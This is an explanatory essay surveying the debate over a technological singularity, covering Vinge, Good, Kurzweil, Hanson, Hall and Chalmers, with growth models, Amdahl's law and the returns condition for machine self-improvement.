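# Is a Technological Singularity Inevitable, Desirable or Required? The Debate among Nanotechnology and AI Commentators

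## What is meant by a singularity, and who has argued about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which intelligence greater than any human's drives technical progress, and change comes faster than people can understand or control. Writers on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology have argued about the idea since the 1980s. They have often debated at once whether such a transition must come, whether it would be good, and whether humanity needs it.

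The word comes from mathematics, where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, it means a point at which an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results. In theory, there is one at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history. In 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever-accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

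The present debate goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. He began speaking on the subject in the 1980s and brought it to a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes von Neumann's remark and then narrows it. Von Neumann, he thinks, had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the superhuman intellect is the essence, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He names four ways in which such an intellect could arrive:

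- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find means to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge groups networks and human-computer interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. He suspects that this is an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He writes that even in 1993, a Ph.D. with a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. Having several routes also makes him more confident that one will work, but the four are not fully independent, because all except the biological one depend on better computer hardware.

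In 1993, Vinge forecast from decades of steady improvement in hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

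Vinge uses an analogy with evolution to explain why a smarter mind would change the pace of everything else. Natural selection tests a solution by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran these tests faster still would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and it could also design its own successors. The British statistician I. J. Good had already named this last process, in which machines design ever better machines, an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

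An intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field is usually called a superintelligence. Vinge distinguishes a "weak" kind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that is also qualitatively better. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A singularity is a transition, so a superintelligence could in principle exist without one, for instance if it were slow, expensive or uninterested in research.

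### One word, several claims

Vinge's essay combines several ideas, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three of them. Verticality is the claim that technical development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that somebody or something will create a greater-than-human intellect. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond a certain point we can foresee almost nothing. Vinge seemed to hold all three, but it was unclear which belonged to the definition of a singularity. If the first two proved true but the aftermath was fairly easy to foresee, we could say either that no singularity had occurred or that one had occurred and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

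Bostrom calls this a purely verbal question, but his doubt about unpredictability is substantive. The claim that a singularity is unpredictable is very strong, since it denies that we can know anything about what follows. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to steer towards a desirable singularity, because no present action would have foreseeable effects after it. If the claim is fully true, the question of whether a singularity would be good has no answer.

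Vinge himself gave some ground in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message to a mailing list that reduces his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither claim involves verticality, and "less understandable" is much milder than the opaque wall across the future that his 1993 essay describes.

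Anders Sandberg, a writer on transhumanism (the movement to improve human beings through technology), had sorted singularities differently, into three types. One is a transcension, in which people become something unknowable by augmenting themselves or by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Another is a prediction horizon, a date after which we can no longer follow what is going on. Because it depends on the observer's limits, it could arrive without anyone becoming more than human.

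Sandberg's remaining variety, the inflexion point, points almost the other way. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, expresses it with the logistic equation

X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t)

where X is the stock of knowledge, r a growth rate and K the ceiling on what anyone can know. While X is small, growth is nearly exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K, and after that it slows as less and less remains to find. On this reading the singularity is the moment of most rapid change, with calmer times to follow.

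By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity" in use. They included a "complexity disaster", in which a society grows too interconnected to stay stable, and literally infinite progress, which he thought few if any people found plausible. He saw three main groupings, which he credited to Bostrom: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Writers also disagree about whether a singularity would be local (one machine or small group pulling ahead) or global, and whether it would take hours or generations.

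The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his version of the singularity on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress builds on itself and so grows exponentially or faster. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) describes the result as a merger of human and machine intelligence, so people take part in it. The economist Robin Hanson instead uses the idea of growth modes, periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, as it did under farming and then, much faster, under industry. He defines a singularity as a jump to a faster mode, which, as Sandberg notes, implies that several have already happened.

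The term is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. If "singularity" means accelerating change, this is a claim about a trend, and one can check it against data. The claim would be true in Vinge's sense only if a superhuman intellect were already driving progress, which a smooth curve cannot establish.

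### Molecular manufacturing and its readers

The nanotechnology in this debate is molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, which is the proposed use of programmed machines to build products by positioning molecules. Ordinary factories cut, melt and mix matter in bulk. A molecular manufacturing system would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, let it bond there, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A nanofactory is a proposed desktop-scale device that would use vast numbers of these tools in parallel to make small parts, then join them into larger parts and finally into a finished product. Since a nanofactory would itself be made of such parts, it could build another nanofactory. If each one took a day to copy itself, a single machine would become about a billion in thirty days, given enough raw material and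 power. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and commentators disagree about whether anybody could.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought molecular manufacturing to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which also has a chapter on thinking machines. People hoping for either technology had a practical reason to want the other. Molecular machinery was expected to allow computers far smaller and faster than any then in existence, and automated engineers could handle the design of products with trillions of precisely placed parts, which would be hopeless to do by hand. The arguments were also similar, because a machine that copies itself and a machine that improves itself both use their output to increase their capacity. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* lists superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology together as technologies that could radically transform the human condition.

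The early nanotechnology study groups called the moment when Mark Miller, one of their members, realised that nanotechnology would change everything the "Miller point". The phrase comes from Ed Regis's book *Nano*. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1* cites it and argues that the popular idea of the Singularity borrows a lot from what Drexler had called the Breakthrough.

### Where people have argued about it

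Drexler and Christine Peterson helped found the Foresight Institute in 1986, a non-profit organisation meant to prepare society for nanotechnology. *Singularity, part 1* opens a series that J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, wrote for the institute in 2009. Hall asked if, when and how a singularity would happen, why anyone should care, and what, if anything, to do about it. He provisionally treated explosive economic growth as a fair stand-in for the Singularity, which is closer to Hanson's meaning than to Vinge's. He also denied that the future is as unknowable as it is reputed to be. He thought that saying only that smarter machines will solve our problems means giving up on knowing whether to work for the Singularity or avoid it.

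Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 with a narrower purpose. They thought molecular manufacturing was feasible and possibly near, and wrote about its consequences, such as arms races, economic disruption and the question of who should control nanofactories.

The most careful early examination of Vinge's own claims was *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection of comments that Hanson compiled in 1998. He invited 34 people who thought about the future professionally or as a hobby, and 13 contributed, including Bostrom and Sandberg. Good, Drexler and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were invited but did not contribute comments. Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group with high hopes for life extension and self-improvement through technology.

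Most contributors were already sympathetic to radical technology, which affected their objections. Vinge observed that his usual audiences balked at the idea of human-level machines, whereas this group mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson had focused the discussion on Vinge's opinions because people who saw "big fast change coming" rarely agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He was only partly satisfied with the result, and complained in a message that many participants still preferred their own concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes and disputes this message in *Singularity*.

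Ten years later, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the subject with a quite different tone. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor's introduction, compares the movement to a religion and declares that the emperor has no clothes. The contributors included Hanson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, and Vinge, who had the last word. The physicist Richard Jones wrote about nanotechnology in "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", and the philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the whole story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

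The introduction mainly criticizes Kurzweil's hope that people now alive might escape death by uploading their minds. Even if that hope failed completely, Vinge's two points of 1998 would be unaffected, because neither is a claim about living longer. The editor accepted that machines would one day be conscious but disputed the timetable.

### Inevitable, good, needed

Definitions of the singularity sometimes assume an answer to the question being debated. *Singularity*, a glossary entry on the news site Nanotechnology Now, defines the term as the stage at which we can no longer predict the ramifications of technology, but adds that people generally expect "across-the-board positive changes" from it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because nobody can say that the ramifications will be positive if they are impossible to predict.

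The word "inevitable" also needs care. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil takes the exponential trend in technology to prove that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". That could mean that it will happen whatever anyone does (strong inevitability), or that it will happen if certain conditions hold (conditional inevitability). The conditions are that a singularity is possible at all, that no disaster interrupts the work, and that people do not deliberately hold back from it.

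Calling a singularity conditionally inevitable means more than that it will happen unless it doesn't. It implies that some process already under way leads to a singularity without anyone having to aim at one. Anyone who makes the claim has to identify that process, because the absence of obstacles is not enough, just as a full kettle on an unlit hob stays cold even if nobody stops it from boiling.

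Vinge's own position falls between the two. He writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", on the ground that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid it. That leaves no room for restraint, but it keeps the condition of possibility, and he took this condition seriously. In 1993 he allowed that single neurons might do far more computing than most people assumed, which would leave the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Five years later he ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. (He called the betting foolish and attached no probabilities.)

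The distinction matters for relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up research into technologies that people judge too dangerous. Relinquishment is pointless if strong inevitability is true, but coherent if only conditional inevitability is. Conditional inevitability also does not require technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows a fixed course of its own. Sandberg compares the case to population models, which can describe large-scale trends even if each couple decides for itself whether to have children.

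Whether a singularity is inevitable, in either sense, is a separate question from whether it is desirable. Vinge thought a singularity could not be prevented and listed the physical extinction of the human race among its possible results, so on his view it is inevitable but may be neither desirable nor required. Someone else might think a singularity desirable but neither inevitable nor required, because they believe that a superintelligence would cure diseases and make everyone rich, that humanity could manage tolerably without one, and that the engineering will probably fail.

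"Needed" is harder to separate from "good", because people tend to approve of whatever saves them. A patient who will die unless his leg is amputated needs the operation, even though it will leave him worse off than before he fell ill and the surgeon may not arrive in time. Similarly, a singularity would be needed if nothing less could avert some danger, even if the world that followed was poorer in much of what people value now, and even if the singularity never came. Anyone who claims a singularity is needed also has to say what it is needed for. People might need a superintelligence to survive, to end poverty or to live for a thousand years, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

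## Inevitable because growth keeps accelerating?

Conditional inevitability requires a process that already leads to a singularity, and Kurzweil proposes technological progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters go wrong because they assume today's pace of change will continue, when the pace has been rising since life began.

### From computing to all technology

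The argument begins with feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods for the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil treats technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially too. He calls this "double" exponential growth.

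His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Five successive technologies produced this curve: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last.

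Kurzweil then widens the claim. He finds exponential growth in DNA sequencing, memory, communications, the number of internet hosts and the miniaturisation of machines, and concludes that the law "applies to all of technology". By his reckoning the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (The figure comes out if each decade gets credit for the rate it reaches at its end. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years.)

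That is a large step, because progress, unlike calculations per second per dollar, has no agreed unit. Kurzweil uses paradigm shifts, meaning changes in the basic approach to a problem, but somebody has to decide which changes count. The forecaster Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from several sources and found that a logistic curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up and slower change to come. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and got a rate that doubles every decade. Sandberg also warns that recent events are easier to remember and look more dramatic, which by itself would make history seem to speed up. Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which rests on five data points, predicts that the great shifts in human thought will converge on the year 2053.

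In the Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* (2008), Kurzweil also applies his law of accelerating returns to nanotechnology, calling it "an information technology", whose capability should therefore double about every year. But this classification does not establish that molecular manufacturing will advance at that rate, because a nanofactory would depend on tools that can hold and place molecules as well as on design files, which are information.

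If growth follows a formula, one can read dates off it. Kurzweil fits the twentieth-century computing data with

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He puts the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection). Under this formula, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. He adds that even large errors in the brain estimate would move the dates by only a few years. If the formula holds, he is right, because at its growth rate for the 2020s a tenfold error would move the date by about three years.

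These dates are for the price of hardware. Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and expects the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, with the help of blood-cell-sized robots that scan it from inside by 2030. His better-known forecasts also depend on that software, so they could fail even if the curve holds perfectly. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports them as an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence, through merger with machines, by 2045.

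### What the equations assume

Feedback can produce slowing growth, steady growth or something literally infinite, depending on how strong it is. A simple equation covers all three cases:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is the stock of technology, dx/dt is the amount added per year, and k sets the basic rate. The number e is the strength of the feedback. If e is 0, the yearly addition is proportional to what already exists, which is ordinary exponential growth. If e is below 0, the percentage growth rate falls as the stock gets larger. If e is above 0, the percentage rate rises, and x reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from x = 1, the solution for any e other than 0 is x = (1 − e·k·t)^(−1/e), so with positive e the date of divergence is t = 1/(e·k). With k = 0.05 a year:

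| Year | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

For the first two decades, the columns are so close that patchy historical data might not be enough to tell them apart. The date of the divergence is also very sensitive to e, coming after 200 years at e = 0.1 and after 2,000 years at e = 0.01.

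Kurzweil denies that anything becomes infinite. He thinks that growth will only look vertical to people with our present limitations. In his model computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computer power, which gives the e = 0 case. He then assumes that spending on computers grows exponentially on its own account, and multiplies that in. This does yield a double exponential, of the form exp(C·exp(at)), and his fit to the data has that form. (The formula he prints for the model itself simplifies to exp(C·t²), whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. It looks like a slip in the algebra.)

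More seriously, Sandberg asks why spending should grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to technology. If better technology raised spending at all, the model would behave like the equation above with e greater than 0, and diverge. When Kurzweil states his law in words, he says that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. His stated premises therefore lead to the infinity he rejects, and he avoids it only by leaving this premise out of his equations.

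Moravec had explored stronger feedback, starting from Vinge's 1993 essay, which contains no equations. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Human researchers alone add knowledge at a constant rate, which gives ordinary Moore's law. If the computers do the research instead, knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec thought this assumption far too optimistic and tried weaker ones, but many of those also led to infinity in finite time. Even a small difference in the assumed growth rate can change the outcome. A quantity x becomes infinite in finite time if it grows at the rate x·(1 + (log x)²), but not if it grows at the rate x·(1 + log x).

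When Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed these models, Kurzweil objected that he could see no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow as a power of itself greater than 1. He argued that when a network's number of users, n, doubles, its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of n. The network's total value therefore grows as n·log n, which implies double exponential growth in knowledge at most. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster. That is a reasonable judgement, but it means that he chose the equation partly for its outcome.

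Sandberg points out that growth economists do much the same. One argument he cites is that knowledge should neither start from zero nor become infinite at a finite date, which is possible only if e = 0. Sandberg replies that a simplified model does not have to hold for all time. It can describe growth well for centuries, until a factor it omits becomes dominant.

The dispute has carried over into forecasts of explosive growth from AI, which usually means world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains the mechanism: if AI lets capital replace workers, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such models are highly sensitive to the exponent on capital. If it is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns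 eventually slow growth, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates toward infinite output. The two works largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the real economy meets the conditions for explosive growth, which the mathematics alone can't settle.

### Growth in jumps

Hanson sees history as a series of growth modes separated by fairly sudden jumps, not as one curve that gets steadily steeper. He sets out the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, using population as a stand-in for output in the hunting era:

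| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings so far (2008) | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 | about 60-fold |

If the number of doublings per mode is roughly constant, another jump is overdue. Hanson also counts 16 doublings in an earlier era of brain growth, and if the current mode lasts as many, the jump would come around 2075.

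Most inventions don't change the growth rate, because each improves only a small part of the economy. Hanson therefore looks for something that affects nearly all of it, and chooses human labour, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. To explain why centuries of automation haven't already caused a jump in growth, he pictures tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. So far the water has covered a little land at a time, and automating those tasks has made the remaining human work more valuable. But if machines come close to human ability across all tasks, the next small rise could flood a whole plateau of jobs at once. The economy could then manufacture workers much faster than families can raise and educate them.

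He then applies the old speed-ups to the present economy, which would "soon double in somewhere from a week to a month". This range does not quite match his table, because fifteen years divided by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. It fits better with a doubling time of 6.3 years, which Sandberg says Hanson's original statistical fit gave for industry.

Hall accepts the jumps but not their size. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he objects to the word "singularity", arguing that positive feedback produces exponentials and nothing goes infinite, and he notes that a series of constant jumps would break this rule. If each mode lasted ten doublings and each jump were 60-fold, the modes would last 150 years, two and a half years, two weeks and so on, and infinitely many would fit into about 153 years. Hall avoids this by letting the jumps shrink. The last two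 were 250-fold and 60-fold, a decrease by a factor of about 4, so the next should be about 15-fold, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one.

He offers some independent support for this number. He suggests that each past jump began with a change in how people handled information, with writing and counting coming before farming, and printing and science before industry. The number of scientific papers had been doubling every 15 years since the 1700s, well before the whole economy grew that fast. Computers and the internet double roughly every year, so perhaps the next economy will too. Hall calls this "a shot in the dark", and expects the change to take about a decade, in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

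The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. With Hanson's fitted doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, the past jumps become 246-fold and 144-fold. Hall's method then gives a next jump of about 84-fold, after which the world economy would double every four weeks instead of every year. Nobody disputes that industry grew much faster than farming, but the forecast extrapolates from two jumps, and the size of one depends on which estimate of modern growth the forecaster picks.

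The older figures are even less reliable. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so economists infer it from guesses about population. The statistics do not clearly favour separate growth modes either. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the fast modern phase could be a new mode or a late stretch of continuous acceleration. Hanson is more careful than some who quote him. The abstract of his *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that the opening of his IEEE Spectrum article was too bold, because his last draft had said that a discontinuity "may" follow and the printed version said that he expected one.

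### Limits and bottlenecks

Nordmann denies the argument's premise that technological change has sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. In his own life, he says, he has seen mainly the growth of computing. He thinks the steep rise in productivity since 1750 proves little, since it also reflects the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour. His account is a useful corrective to Kurzweil's lists, but it is just as selective. One reader who at first shared Nordmann's impression wrote down what had changed since about 1957, and the list was very long.

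His other objection is better. He argues that even if progress has accelerated, Moore's law will run into physical limits, and that enthusiasts wrongly extend it indefinitely and apply it to fields where nobody has shown that it holds. For example, brain-machine interfaces let people send 2 bits per minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 four years later. Some forecasters concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. But the user had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and better electronics would not reduce that effort.

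On physical limits, Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and eventually levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that a new approach takes over whenever an old one runs out, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. Computing had already changed technologies four times, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Some critics compare technology to a rabbit population that runs out of food. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and on the variety of its surroundings, neither of which runs out in the same way.

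The record in computing does support Kurzweil, but it consists of four transitions from one technology to the next, all in one industry. Engineers found a successor each time they needed one, but nothing in his law explains why a successor must exist. He also says that the ultimate limits of matter and energy will not matter in this century, which is hard to reconcile with his own formula. It gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. Sandberg estimates that physics allows a one-kilogram, one-metre system to hold at most about 10^43 bits. To reach 10^58 calculations per second, a machine of that size would have to work through its entire memory a million billion times a second, even if it held the maximum.

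In the very long run, growth in anything that needs matter has to slow. Even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Sandberg allows that knowledge may escape this limit, but it may face another. He also describes Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of the money spent, so exponentially rising budgets produce only steady progress.

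Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. A *Summary* of the paper cites drug and agricultural research, where returns on spending have diminished rapidly. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, notes however that past slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation such as the Enlightenment. Diminishing returns in existing fields would not rule out another burst.

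Bottlenecks are a problem even if no final limit is near. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on them. If a share p of a job can go s times faster and the rest cannot speed up, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work cannot be sped up, the whole can at most double in speed, however fast the other half becomes. If a tenth cannot be sped up, the limit is tenfold. Hall's 15-fold jump would require at least about 93 percent of the economy's work to speed up, and Hanson's 60-fold jump would require at least about 98 percent.

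The same reasoning explains why Hanson does not expect nanotechnology alone to bring a jump. He thinks it would cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of US output when he wrote. Even if manufactured goods became free, the other nine-tenths of output would cost as much as before, and the whole economy would gain about 11 percent. Amdahl's law also applies to Nordmann's interface, where human concentration is the slow step.

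Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but in an economy people can redesign a process to avoid its slow step, or buy less of whatever stays expensive. The limits above are therefore not strict ceilings on growth, but a forecaster still has to say what will happen to clinical trials, construction, court cases and everything else that now runs at human or natural speed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* similarly doubts that a shortage of skilled workers is all that now holds back technology outside AI, though it considers it plausible that automating AI research would make AI systems much better very quickly.

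### What the record can establish

Kurzweil's law implies that growth should by now be visibly faster than it was in 2001. Economic output is an imperfect measure of technology, but Hanson and Hall chose it, and its growth has not sped up. Hanson noted in 2008 that world output had grown fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of recent acceleration. Coefficient Giving describes growth as roughly constant since 1900. In the mid-2020s the world economy has been growing by roughly 3 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years, compared with 15 years for Hanson and one year for Hall.

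Growth has accelerated over the longer term. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. He agreed that output had grown only exponentially since 1950, but saw the open question as whether there is still room to reach 10 or 100 percent a year. The long record makes that possibility worth taking seriously, though there has been no sign of it in the last few decades.

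AI systems improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026, far faster than output grew. This fits Kurzweil's picture of information technology but provides little evidence about the value of e. Most tests of ability have a top score, so results level off once systems reach it, whether or not the systems are still improving. A steep rise in one technology is also compatible with Hanson's view, in which growth barely changes until machines can do most of what people do.

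Kurzweil has made at least one forecast outside computing that is nearly due. In 2008 he told readers of The Christian Science Monitor that solar power was doubling every two years and at that rate could meet all the world's energy needs within 20 years. The deadline is now two years away, so on that schedule solar should be supplying about half of all energy. It has grown enormously but still supplies only a small fraction.

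Population growth is a closer parallel to the singularity argument because its acceleration was long, measurable and well explained. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised more food, and more food supported more people. The economist Michael Kremer's model of this loop has e equal to 1, and he found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the data and found that it reached infinity in November 2026. The actual population left the curve around 1970 because people had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the link between more food and more people. Neither a catastrophe nor a food shortage was the cause.

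Economists who extrapolate other parts of the record reach different conclusions. Nordhaus (2016) mentions the "Limits to Growth" school, whose computer models produced overshoot and decline, and Robert Gordon's argument that a shortage of fundamental inventions may slow the leading economies. A past trend can make one of these futures more likely, but it cannot make any of them inevitable, because the trend continues only while its causes do, and some of those causes are decisions. Kurzweil writes that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and people can stop competing or run out of money.

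In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, Hall's estimate of the date depends on funding. He thought a large, well-funded effort might produce early prototypes of nanomachines within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to fund one, so he guessed 2030 or 2040 instead, and asked how soon people would have landed on the moon without the Apollo project.

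## Inevitable because machines will improve themselves?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on a historical curve. All it needs is one machine that designs machines better than people do. He set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
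2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

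He goes from a machine that designs better than people to one that can improve on itself with little explanation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. If people built the machine, then humans can build machines that good. A machine that designs better than any human can build something better than the best humans can build, so it can build something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than its maker, or whether anyone, human or machine, will go on building.

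### Chalmers's premises and their proviso

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
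- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++, or AI far beyond human level, before too long unless something prevents it. Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

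Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He accepts that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat, but he finds such replies unconvincing.

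Whether people can extend the first AI to greater intelligence depends on how they build it, because some methods of making intelligent beings are hard to improve. Chalmers observes that getting better at biological reproduction would not give us more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, the method that AI companies now use, looks much easier to extend, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

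Amplification restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. If each machine can build one significantly more intelligent than itself, enough repetitions will produce a superintelligence. A hundred generations might be plenty, so the process does not have to continue forever.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include nuclear war, shortages of energy or money, lack of interest and active prevention. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would stop a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they would make the amplification premise false.

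The proviso makes this an argument for conditional inevitability. If the premises are true, people and their machines will be able to produce a superintelligence, but it does not follow that they will. Chalmers says that nothing within the study of AI can rule out defeaters. He thinks the most likely ones are motivational, including a deliberate decision to hold back. An argument for the strong kind of inevitability would also have to show that no defeater will occur.

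### The returns condition

The amplification premise rests on the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Without it, machines could improve themselves forever and gain little. Suppose one generation improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, as Good's argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

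Self-improvement speeds up only if each gain in ability makes the next proportional gain quicker. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and the total stays below 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months however many there are. If each instead takes 10 percent longer than the one before, no explosion follows.

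| Doublings | Gain in ability | Each takes 80% of the time before | Each takes the same time | Each takes 110% of the time before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 40 months | 60 months | 73 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 54 months | 120 months | 191 months |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 59 months | 240 months | 687 months |
| Infinitely many | unlimited | 60 months | never | never |

Even the slowest machine becomes a thousand times as capable in 16 years, so failing the returns condition rules out an explosion but not very large changes.

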